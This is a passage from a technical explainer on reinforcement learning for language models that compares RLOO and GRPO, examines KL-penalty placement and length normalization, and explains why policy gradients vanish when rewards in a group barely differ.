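The response with reward 0.5 contributes nothing to the gradient estimate because its reward equals the group average. Shrinking the spread of the rewards tenfold makes every advantage ten times smaller. The score vectors do not depend on the rewards, so the gradient estimate from these responses also shrinks tenfold.

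The level of the rewards doesn't affect the advantages. Four bad responses with rewards of 0.14, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.07 get the same small advantages as the squeezed group, as do four excellent ones with 0.94, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.87. With a verifier, one right answer among four gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer gets −1/3. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and RLOO doesn't update the policy on that prompt, whereas PPO can still push the policy at random if its critic is inaccurate.

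### Noise in the baseline

The average of a few rewards is only a rough estimate of the policy's expected reward. Titsias and Shi proved that RLOO's variance is never lower than it would be with the true expected reward as the baseline.

The toy policy from the first section receives rewards of 5 and 4 with equal probability, and its true gradient is 0.25. With $G=2$, the RLOO estimate is 0.5 if the two samples differ and 0 if they are the same. Each case happens half the time, so the estimate is correct on average, with a typical error of 0.25. With $G=4$, the typical error falls to 0.10. Without a baseline, it would be 1.59 with two samples and 1.13 with four, so using even one other response as the baseline removes most of the noise in this example.

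Unlike a critic's predictions, the group average has no systematic error. It also stays up to date as the policy improves, because each training step computes it from new responses, whereas a critic has to relearn its predictions.

### From route planning to language models

The idea is older than its use in language models. Titsias and Shi credit Salimans and Knowles (2014) with an early version. *Variational inference for Monte Carlo objectives* (Mnih and Rezende, 2016) used the other samples in a set to reduce the noise in each sample's learning signal, with almost no extra computation.

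Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) applied this baseline to sequence models in a short workshop paper, *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* They trained a neural network on the travelling salesman problem, where it had to propose a short tour through 20 points. Sampling several tours for the same set of points gave them a baseline, and the network needed less data to reach the same performance. This also saved computation, because the part of the network that processes the points had to run only once per set.

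Sampling without replacement, so that no tour appeared twice, improved the results further. This probably matters less for language models, whose long responses rarely repeat word for word. In a follow-up, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), the same researchers called the version with replacement "simple yet strong" and said they knew of no recent work on such estimators that had compared against it.

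### The case for dropping the critic

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) proposed RLOO as a replacement for PPO in RLHF. They argued that PPO is designed to prevent problems that rarely arise when training starts from a capable language model. After the first token of a response, a fine-tuned Llama model gave the most likely next token about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 together more than 90%. They expected such a concentrated policy to produce less gradient noise than a randomly initialized network, too little to justify biasing the gradient to reduce it.

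Their tests of PPO supported this. They tried values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 for the GAE parameter $\lambda$. Higher values gave higher rewards, and the best was 1, which introduces the least bias. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

They also questioned treating each token as a separate action. In a video game, a move can have an uncertain outcome, and rewards can arrive along the way. But when a language model adds a token, the next state is the old text plus that token, and the reward model scores only the finished response. One can therefore treat the prompt as the only state and the complete response as a single action, which reduces the task to a bandit problem.

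This simplification keeps the gradient correct, but token-level advantages from an accurate critic may still be useful. Only experiments can show whether real critics are accurate enough to help, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not test tasks that reward intermediate steps.

### The 2024 comparison

Ahmadian and colleagues used two datasets of human preferences. TL;DR has 93,000 preference pairs for summaries of Reddit posts, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset has 112,000 training pairs from dialogues. The team trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia on both datasets and the 7-billion-parameter Llama on HH only. For each combination of model and dataset, all methods that needed a reward model used the same one.

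They then took 1,000 test prompts and asked GPT-4 to compare each trained model's response with a reference from the dataset. For HH, the reference was the response that people had preferred. The comparison included four alternatives to PPO and RLOO:

- REINFORCE treats the response as one action and uses the average of all past rewards as its baseline.
- Vanilla policy gradient works on tokens and keeps a learned baseline, but sets $\lambda=1$ and drops clipping.
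- RAFT samples several responses and fine-tunes the policy only on the one with the highest reward.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $G=4$ | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
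| RLOO, $G=2$ | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, 2 samples | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 percentage points. The paper's introduction reports that plain REINFORCE, in its "vanilla policy gradient" form, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3%, but the win rates in the table give gaps of 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. The smallest gap could be chance, because the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2 points on 1,000 prompts. Most of the differences between REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient could also be chance, so the table gives only weak evidence that treating the response as one action improves the result, though it suggests that doing so does little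 harm.

The largest gap is probably due as much to that PPO run as to PPO itself. On HH, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote responses of 16.5 tokens on average, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses and 104.4 for DPO. The judge had to choose the more helpful response, which puts very short ones at a disadvantage. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT but only two for PPO and vanilla policy gradient, so a better-tuned PPO might have come closer.

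RLOO's lead over RAFT is easier to interpret, since both methods sampled the same number of responses per prompt. RLOO did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 9.9 points. RAFT discards every response except the best, so a ranking error can train the model to imitate a poor one. RLOO uses all the responses and weights them by their advantages. Adding random noise to the rewards reduced RAFT's performance much more than RLOO's at the higher noise levels.

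These results come from models of about 7 billion parameters writing short responses, with GPT-4 as the judge instead of people. They showed in 2024 that RLHF could work well without a critic, but they don't show how RLOO compares with a well-tuned PPO on long reasoning problems.

### RLOO in current use

In November 2026, Gao and colleagues called group-based methods, in which they included GRPO and RLOO, the default for reinforcement learning on language models. GRPO is the better known, but researchers still choose RLOO for its simplicity and low memory use. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used RLOO in all its experiments, with 32 responses per prompt. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used it to train with a preference-based reward model, and *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) used it to train models that write code.

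The open-source training library TRL includes an implementation of RLOO that works with both reward models and verifiers. According to Hugging Face's documentation page, *RLOO Trainer*, it subtracts the KL penalty for the whole response from the response's reward before computing the baseline. By default, it makes one update per batch, so it needs no clipping.

If developers reuse a batch for several updates, TRL clips a probability ratio as PPO does, but computes one ratio for the whole response. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with software tools, also uses clipped weights for whole responses. A response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small changes compound quickly. If each of 100 tokens becomes 0.2% more likely, the ratio reaches 1.22, which is outside PPO's common range of 0.8 to 1.2. A clipping range that suits single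 tokens may therefore be far too narrow for long responses.

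## GRPO: rewards centered and scaled within a group

GRPO uses a group of responses in place of a critic, as RLOO does, but keeps PPO's clipping of each token's probability ratio. It also divides every advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Shao, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2024) introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* and used it to improve a 7-billion-parameter model at mathematics. They wanted to avoid PPO's critic, which takes a lot of memory and is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token. They added that comparing responses to the same question suits reward models, which learn from such comparisons.

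### One training step

A GRPO step runs as follows:

1. For each prompt in a batch, sample $G$ responses from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model or a verifier to get the rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$.
3. Compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these rewards, and give the $i$-th response the advantage $A_i=(R_i-\mu)/\sigma$.
4. Assign $A_i$ to every token of that response.
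5. Update the policy, once or several times, to increase the objective below, averaged over the prompts.

$$J(\theta)=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio for the $t$-th token, and $D_{i,t}$ is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model at that token.

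At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1. If we leave out the KL term and write $s_i$ for the score vector of $y_i$, the gradient for one prompt is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma\,|y_i|}\,s_i$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the RLOO estimate with each response's term divided by $\sigma$, which differs between prompts, and by $|y_i|$, which differs between responses.

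### Scaling by the standard deviation

The four rewards from the RLOO example have a standard deviation of 0.255. After squeezing, it is 0.0255.

| Reward | Minus the mean | GRPO advantage | Squeezed reward | Minus the mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.57 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 | 0.49 | −0.01 | −0.39 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 | 0.47 | −0.03 | −1.18 |

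Squeezing the rewards made RLOO's advantages ten times smaller, but it leaves GRPO's unchanged, as does any other positive rescaling. In every group with unequal rewards, the squared advantages average exactly 1, so a group with nearly equal rewards gets advantages of the same overall size as a group with widely spread rewards. Researchers disagree about whether this is desirable.

If all the rewards are equal, the formula gives 0/0. Programs avoid this by adding a small constant to the standard deviation, 0.0001 in Lambert's example code, so the advantages of a zero-spread group are zero. In any other group, the constant multiplies the advantages by $\sigma/(\sigma+0.0001)$. This reduces the squeezed group's advantages by 0.4% and halves those of a group whose standard deviation is 0.0001. GRPO therefore compensates for a small spread unless the spread is close to the constant.

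Programs also differ in how they compute $\sigma$. The table divides the sum of squared deviations by $G$, but PyTorch's standard function, which Lambert's code uses, divides by $G-1$ by default. This raises $\sigma$ from 0.255 to 0.294 and lowers the best response's advantage from 1.57 to 1.36. Dividing by $G-1$ multiplies every advantage by $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$, which is 0.87 for four responses and 0.99 for 64, so the choice hardly matters in large groups.

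### Clipping and repeated updates

Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect in their main experiment. Clipping matters when developers split a large batch into several updates, but it may not be enough to keep training stable. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) first trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and split each batch of 512 prompts into 16 updates of 32. The model's responses grew shorter during training, and its scores on two mathematics tests fell. Training was stable when they used 64 prompts per batch and a single update.

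Later methods use the ratio differently. *Group sequence policy optimization* (GSPO) uses one ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. This mean doesn't compound small changes over a long response as the product would, so clipping has roughly the same effect on short and long responses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, keeps token ratios but drops a response with a negative advantage from the clipped term if the current policy has moved too far from the policy that generated the response.

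### The KL penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. Shao and colleagues instead put it directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes (here, $-J$), to keep the computation of the advantages simple. For each sampled token, they compute

$$D_{i,t}=u-1-\log u,\qquad u=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

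Over tokens sampled from the policy, $u$ averages 1, so $D_{i,t}$ and $-\log u$ have the same average, the KL divergence at that position. $D_{i,t}$ is never negative, though $-\log u$ can be. For a token with probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference model, $D_{i,t}$ is 0.19 and $-\log u$ is 0.69. If the probabilities are swapped, $D_{i,t}$ is 0.31 and $-\log u$ is −0.69.

The placement of the KL penalty makes a large difference when the task rewards are tied. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are wrong and get a task reward of 0, and their log-probabilities under the policy exceed those under the reference model by 12, 10, 10 and 8. With $\beta=0.04$ and the penalty in the reward, their rewards are −0.48, −0.40, −0.40 and −0.32. RLOO's advantages are only −0.11, 0, 0 and 0.11. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of 0.057, so its advantages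 are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

Lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 barely helps, because the two outer advantages are still ±1.32, even with 0.0001 added to the standard deviation. If the penalty were in the reward, GRPO would therefore make ordinary-sized updates on every prompt that the policy always fails or always solves, based only on closeness to the reference model.

If the penalty is in the loss, all four advantages are zero, so the clipped term contributes nothing. The KL term still contributes a gradient of $\beta(u-1)$ times each token's score vector, before the division by response length. This makes a token more likely if the reference model gives it a higher probability than the policy does, and less likely if the probability is lower. A zero-spread group therefore still moves the policy toward the reference model, in proportion to $\beta$.

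However, this is not the gradient of the KL penalty in the training objective. Even for a single token, the correct weight is $\beta\log u$. The table leaves out the factor $\beta$.

| Policy's probability compared with the reference model's | GRPO's weight, $u-1$ | Correct weight, $\log u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| 1.1 times as high | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| a tenth as high | 9 | 2.3 |

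The weights are nearly equal while the two models are close. When the models are far apart, GRPO's penalty is too weak on tokens that are much more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and too strong on tokens that are much less likely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* attributes noisy updates and unstable training to the large positive weights on these less likely tokens. GRPO's term also leaves out how an early token affects the penalties on later ones. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show that the term's average gradient at each token is the gradient of a different divergence, the one with the policy and the reference model swapped.

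They also compared the placements in training on mathematics problems. Both GRPO's loss term and the plain log-ratio in the reward gave stable training, but the log-ratio gave better models. For Qwen2.5-7B at $\beta=0.05$, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 16% and 4%. Moving GRPO's own estimator into the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every $\beta$ they tried.

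*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, advises developers to put the log-ratio in the reward, citing this kind of evidence. But Shah and colleagues made that comparison with RLOO's advantages, which aren't divided by the standard deviation. The advice may not apply to GRPO, where the division would magnify penalty differences in tied groups.

Another option is to leave the penalty in the loss and correct its gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies $D_{i,t}$ by the probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$. At the first update, the ratio is 1 and its gradient is the token's score vector. By the product rule, the score vector therefore has a weight of $(u-1-\log u)+(1-u)=-\log u$ in the penalty's gradient. Subtracting the penalty from the objective gives the correct weight, $\log u$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another correction, used in the open-source library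 veRL, that has the same gradient at the first update. Both corrections treat each token separately, so they still leave out a token's effect on the penalties of later tokens.

Many developers avoid the problem by dropping the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics, and *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, sets $\beta$ to 0.

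### Dividing by response length

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response instead of summing it, so a token in a 1,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 100-token response with the same advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this biases the policy toward short correct answers and long incorrect ones.

The reason is visible in the gradient. If we treat $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as fixed, multiplying a score vector by $(R-\mu)/(\sigma|y|)$ is what REINFORCE would do if that expression were the reward. GRPO therefore acts as if each response earned its advantage divided by its length. With a verifier and a group in which half the responses are right, the advantages are 1 and −1, and the effective rewards are:

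| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Wrong answer | −0.01 | −0.001 |

GRPO favors short answers when they are right and longer answers when they are wrong. This happens only in groups with unequal rewards. If every response in a group is wrong, the advantages are all zero and length has no effect.

Liu and colleagues tested a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of rewards. They called it Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began rising more slowly. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter, without reducing accuracy. This suggests that dividing by length caused some of the growth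 that people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. But the experiment removed both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Nohara and colleagues ran a cleaner test, keeping the standard deviation and changing only the averaging. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, dividing by each response's own length made training unstable, and wrong answers were much longer than right ones. Training was stable on a model that had already learned to write long solutions from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They attribute the difference to how much lengths vary among responses to the same prompt. At the start of training, the standard deviation of length was 110% of the mean for the first model and 45% for the second. The division does less harm when responses have similar lengths, because it then gives their tokens similar weights.

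Two replacements are common. DAPO adds up the terms for all tokens and divides by the total number of tokens, while Dr. GRPO divides by a constant such as the maximum response length. Either way, tokens in short and long responses to the same prompt get equal weight, so a long response has more total influence. Lambert warns that the balance between short and long responses can change, or even flip, if a program processes a batch in several parts and adds up the gradients.

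PPO code can have the same bias. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it. They suspect that the division came from pretraining code, where all sequences have the same length, so averaging is harmless. According to *What Broke & Why*, the same GRPO recipe gives different results in TRL, veRL and Open-R1 because their default averaging differs.

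### Rewards for individual steps

Shao and colleagues also tried GRPO with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The algorithm pools the scores of all steps in the group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. If a response has three steps with normalized scores of 0.5, −1 and 1, the tokens in those steps get advantages of 0.5, 0 and 1. In a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version did better than GRPO with one reward per response. But it needs a reward model that can score unfinished solutions, which a checker of final answers can't do.

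### From DeepSeekMath to current use

For the main DeepSeekMath experiment, Shao and colleagues trained on about 144,000 questions, with 64 responses per question, a limit of 1,024 tokens and $\beta=0.04$. The rewards came from a learned reward model instead of a verifier, although that model's training labels came from checking answers.

Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems of MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test that the reinforcement learning questions didn't cover. When the researchers sampled many answers per problem, the most common answer was right more often than before training, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. Training seems to have made the model more consistent at problems it could already sometimes solve. GRPO also did better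 than methods that fine-tune only on correct responses. The paper did not include a matched comparison with PPO, so these results don't show whether removing the critic helped or hurt accuracy.

GRPO became widely known in January 2025 through DeepSeek-R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to its V3 base model without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. DeepSeek used simple rules to reward correct answers and the required format. For R1, it added a small amount of human-designed data and kept the reinforcement learning.

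Developers have since applied GRPO beyond mathematics. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), for example, uses it to train a research agent. DeepSeek's V3.2 model went through a single GRPO stage that combined reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences. The rewards for reasoning and agent tasks came from rules, while those for general tasks came from a language model that graded responses against criteria specific to each prompt.

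GRPO now refers to several different updates. *DeepSeek-V3.2* still divides by response length but defines the advantage as $R_i-\mu$, without dividing by the standard deviation, so its advantages, like RLOO's, shrink when the rewards move closer together.

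## Why similar rewards give a small gradient

RLOO's advantages shrink when the rewards in a group move closer together. The true gradient shrinks too, so this is not a defect of the estimator. If a policy's responses to a prompt earn similar rewards, the gradient pushes the policy only weakly toward the better ones, even with unlimited samples.

### The gradient as a covariance

Take one prompt. Let $R$ be the reward of a response, $s$ its score vector, $\mu$ the policy's expected reward and $\sigma_R$ the reward spread over the whole policy. Score vectors average to zero, so subtracting $\mu$ from the reward leaves the gradient unchanged:

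$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}[R\,s]=\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)\,s]=\mathrm{Cov}(R,s)$$

The gradient is the covariance between the reward and the score vector, which measures how strongly the two vary together. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its length:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]\big\|\le\sigma_R\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2}$$

The length of the gradient is therefore at most the reward spread times the root-mean-square length of the score vector. This bound does not depend on the average reward $\mu$.

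The gradient can be small even when the spread of rewards is large. If a grader assigned rewards by coin flip, the spread would be large, but the expected gradient would be zero because the rewards would have no relation to the responses.

The same inequality applies to a sampled group. When each advantage is the reward minus the group mean, the length of the gradient estimate is at most the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the root-mean-square length of its score vectors. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) uses the inequality in a proof about right/wrong rewards. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) adds that, for a group of $G$ responses, the variance of these mean-subtracted advantages is $(G-1)/G$ times the policy's reward variance.

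### A better answer that the policy almost never gives

Suppose a policy has two possible answers to a prompt. The usual one earns a reward of 0.2 and the better one earns 1. As in the earlier toy example, a single parameter $\theta$, the better answer's logit, sets that answer's probability to $q=\sigma(\theta)$. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to $\theta$ is $q(1-q)(1-0.2)$.

| Probability of the better answer | Average reward | Reward spread | Gradient |
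|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.072 |
| 1% | 0.208 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| 0.1% | 0.2008 | 0.025 | 0.0008 |

In the bottom row, the policy could still gain almost 0.8 in reward, but the gradient is 250 times smaller than in the top row. The score vector in the bottom row has a root-mean-square length of 0.032. Multiplying this by the reward spread of 0.025 gives 0.0008, which equals the size of the gradient, so the Cauchy–Schwarz limit is exact in this example.

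When training relies on samples, the small average gradient comes from rare large updates. At $q=0.001$, a group of 16 responses contains no better answer 98.4% of the time, and RLOO then leaves the policy unchanged. If the group does contain one, that answer gets an advantage of 0.8. Responses much better than average are necessarily rare when the spread of rewards is small. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) gives a general upper limit of $\sigma_R^2/(\sigma_R^2+c^2)$ on the probability of sampling a response whose reward exceeds the average by at least $c$. With the spread in the bottom row and $c=0.799$, the limit is 0.001, which is the better answer's actual probability.

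### The 2023 theorem

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, identified this obstacle in language model training. For rewards between −1 and 1, their Theorem 1 states that

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]\big\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma_R^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $\gamma$ describes how sensitive the network's logits are to its parameters. At each position, the network computes a logit for every possible next token. The Jacobian is the matrix of these logits' derivatives with respect to the parameters, and its norm is the most a very small parameter change can move the logits, per unit of change. $\gamma$ is the largest such norm over all positions and possible partial responses.

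The proof splits the responses into two groups: those whose reward differs from the average by more than some $c$, and the rest. By Chebyshev's inequality, the first group has total probability at most $\sigma_R^2/c^2$, so it contributes at most $4L\gamma\sigma_R^2/c^2$ to the gradient's length. The second group contributes at most $2L\gamma c$. Choosing $c=\sigma_R^{2/3}$ gives the theorem.

The Cauchy–Schwarz limit is tighter. Razin and colleagues show that a token's score vector has length at most $2\gamma$, so a response's has length at most $2L\gamma$ and the gradient at most $2L\gamma\sigma_R$. At a spread of 0.025, this is about a tenth of the theorem's limit. Each token's score vector also averages to zero given the preceding text, so score vectors at different positions are uncorrelated. Their mean squared lengths therefore add up to that of the response's score vector, which lowers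 the limit to $2\sqrt{L}\,\gamma\sigma_R$. For a 1,000-token response, this is about 32 times smaller. None of these limits is an estimate of the actual gradient, since $\gamma$ is a worst case over all possible texts, but all of them go to zero with the spread.

The theorem extends to PPO. Razin and colleagues proved that PPO's expected gradient differs from the plain policy gradient by at most $12L\gamma/\varepsilon$ times the total variation distance between the current policy and the one that generated the batch. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies assign to any set of responses. It is zero at the first update on a batch, so the original limit applies in full. The limit then loosens quickly. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a distance of 0.01, the extra term is $0.6L\gamma$, which exceeds the original limit of $0.52L\gamma$ for a spread of 0.025.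 The real difference is probably much smaller, because PPO's advantages are also small when rewards are close. But the proof treats the response as one action and uses the policy's true expected reward as the baseline, so it does not cover the false advantages that an inaccurate critic produces.

*DGRO* (2025) proves a similar limit for training on responses from an older policy, where the spread that matters is the older policy's.

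GRPO's division by the standard deviation offsets part of the effect. With large groups, it would make the gradient in the example 16 times smaller at $q=0.001$ than at $q=0.5$, instead of 250 times. For right/wrong rewards, *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) shows that the size of GRPO's expected gradient is at most a constant times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate, so it still goes to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

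### Why Adam does not help

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's typical gradient size. Adam therefore takes steps of roughly normal size even when gradients are small, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so it doesn't change each prompt's share of that gradient. Suppose two prompts contribute gradients of 0.2 and 0.0008 to the same parameter. The second supplies about 0.4% of the total, both before and after Adam rescales it. A higher learning rate doesn't change that share either. Adam could help a prompt that had its own parameters, but all prompts share the same parameters in a language model. If every prompt in a batch has a small spread of rewards, Adam does enlarge the signal, along with any noise.

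### Why supervised fine-tuning still works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses written by people or a stronger model. For an example $y^*$, it minimizes $-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, so the update follows the score vector of $y^*$. The policy does not have to sample $y^*$ itself, and a low probability of $y^*$ does not reduce the weight on its score vector. In the two-answer example at $q=0.001$, the gradient on the logit is 0.999, about 1,250 times the reinforcement learning gradient.

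The difference in training time is just as large. The table shows how long the better answer takes to reach a probability of 50% under plain gradient ascent with tiny steps. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Starting probability | Reinforcement learning, exact gradient | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 135 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,266 | 7.9 |
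| 0.01% | 12,522 | 10.2 |

Making the better answer ten times rarer makes reinforcement learning take about ten times as long, but adds only about 2.3 units of time to supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues proved the same pattern for a linear classifier, where reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to $1/\sigma_R^2$ and supervised fine-tuning needs at most a multiple of $\log(1/\sigma_R)$. For language models in general, the 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues uses the spread to derive a weaker lower bound on training time.

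*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient in which $y^*$ earns a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ and every other response earns 0. The factor $1/\pi_\theta$ exactly offsets how rarely the policy would produce $y^*$. The paper attributes unstable training and overfitting to this factor. Its proposed fix multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, which raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics tests by 15.7 points, compared with 2.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. However, a token with a probability of 0.001 then gets a thousandth of the usual weight, so the fix is probably a poor way to introduce behavior that the model almost never shows.

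### Experiments on the GRUE benchmark

Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in GRUE, a collection of seven text-generation datasets. They used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small by later standards. For each dataset, they sampled ten responses to each of 5,000 training prompts and measured the average and spread of the rewards. Most rewards came from formulas that measure overlap with a reference text. They then trained the models with PPO or supervised fine-tuning.

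Three datasets had many prompts whose rewards had a low average and almost no spread: NarrativeQA (questions about a text), ToTTo (describing a table in a sentence) and CommonGen (writing a sentence from given words). The pretrained models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so their responses were about equally bad.

The correlations in the table are between a prompt's initial reward spread and how much its average reward changed during training. The last three columns give average rewards on the training prompts.

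| Dataset | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, SFT | Reward before | After PPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| IWSLT 2017 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| DailyDialog | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
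| IMDB | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

PPO fell well short of supervised fine-tuning on the three affected datasets and came close to it or beat it on the other four. The correlations are harder to interpret. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the correlation is high for both methods because prompts with little spread already had high rewards and little room to improve. On CommonGen, it is weak even for PPO. The clearest evidence comes from NarrativeQA and ToTTo, where the initial spread mattered much more for PPO than for supervised fine-tuning.

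These results alone don't show whether PPO failed because the gradient was small or only because it sampled too few good responses to estimate the gradient accurately. To rule out the second explanation, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several randomly chosen labels for each example. They then gave one label a reward of 1 and every other label a reward of −1. For 10% of the examples, the label with the reward of 1 was one that the network had learned to give a low probability.

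Reinforcement learning could not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients, although it did well on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning quickly learned both kinds. The result was the same when wrong labels earned 0.5 instead of −1, so a low starting reward was not the cause. These tests used Adam, and plain gradient descent did even worse.

### What failed and what worked

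On the three affected datasets, Razin and colleagues tried three common ways to help training progress: raising the learning rate, raising the sampling temperature (which makes improbable tokens more likely), and adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability more evenly. The table shows the best result for each on NarrativeQA.

| Training | Average training reward |
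|---|---|
| PPO with default settings | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.053 |
| Higher temperature | 0.077 |
| Stronger entropy bonus | 0.080 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 0.537 |

None of the three beat the default settings on any of the datasets. Temperature and entropy bonuses make the policy's output more varied, but almost all possible token sequences are useless, so the extra variety rarely includes a good answer.

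Even a little supervised fine-tuning helped. On NarrativeQA, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1% of the example prompts, for 40% of the usual steps. This left the model noticeably worse than full fine-tuning did, but it greatly reduced the number of prompts whose responses got similar rewards. After PPO, the model reached 96% of the reward it reached with full fine-tuning followed by PPO. This suggests that the examples helped mainly by making good responses common enough for reinforcement learning to find.

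The study did not test large models or rewards learned from human preferences, but developers have since had the same problem with newer models. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because every attempt failed. The run appeared to be working because the loss kept changing, but it lacked the short phase of supervised fine-tuning it needed. *Wan-R1* (2026) trains a video model to solve mazes. It also reports that reinforcement learning worked poorly on a base model that almost never succeeded, and it uses supervised fine-tuning first.

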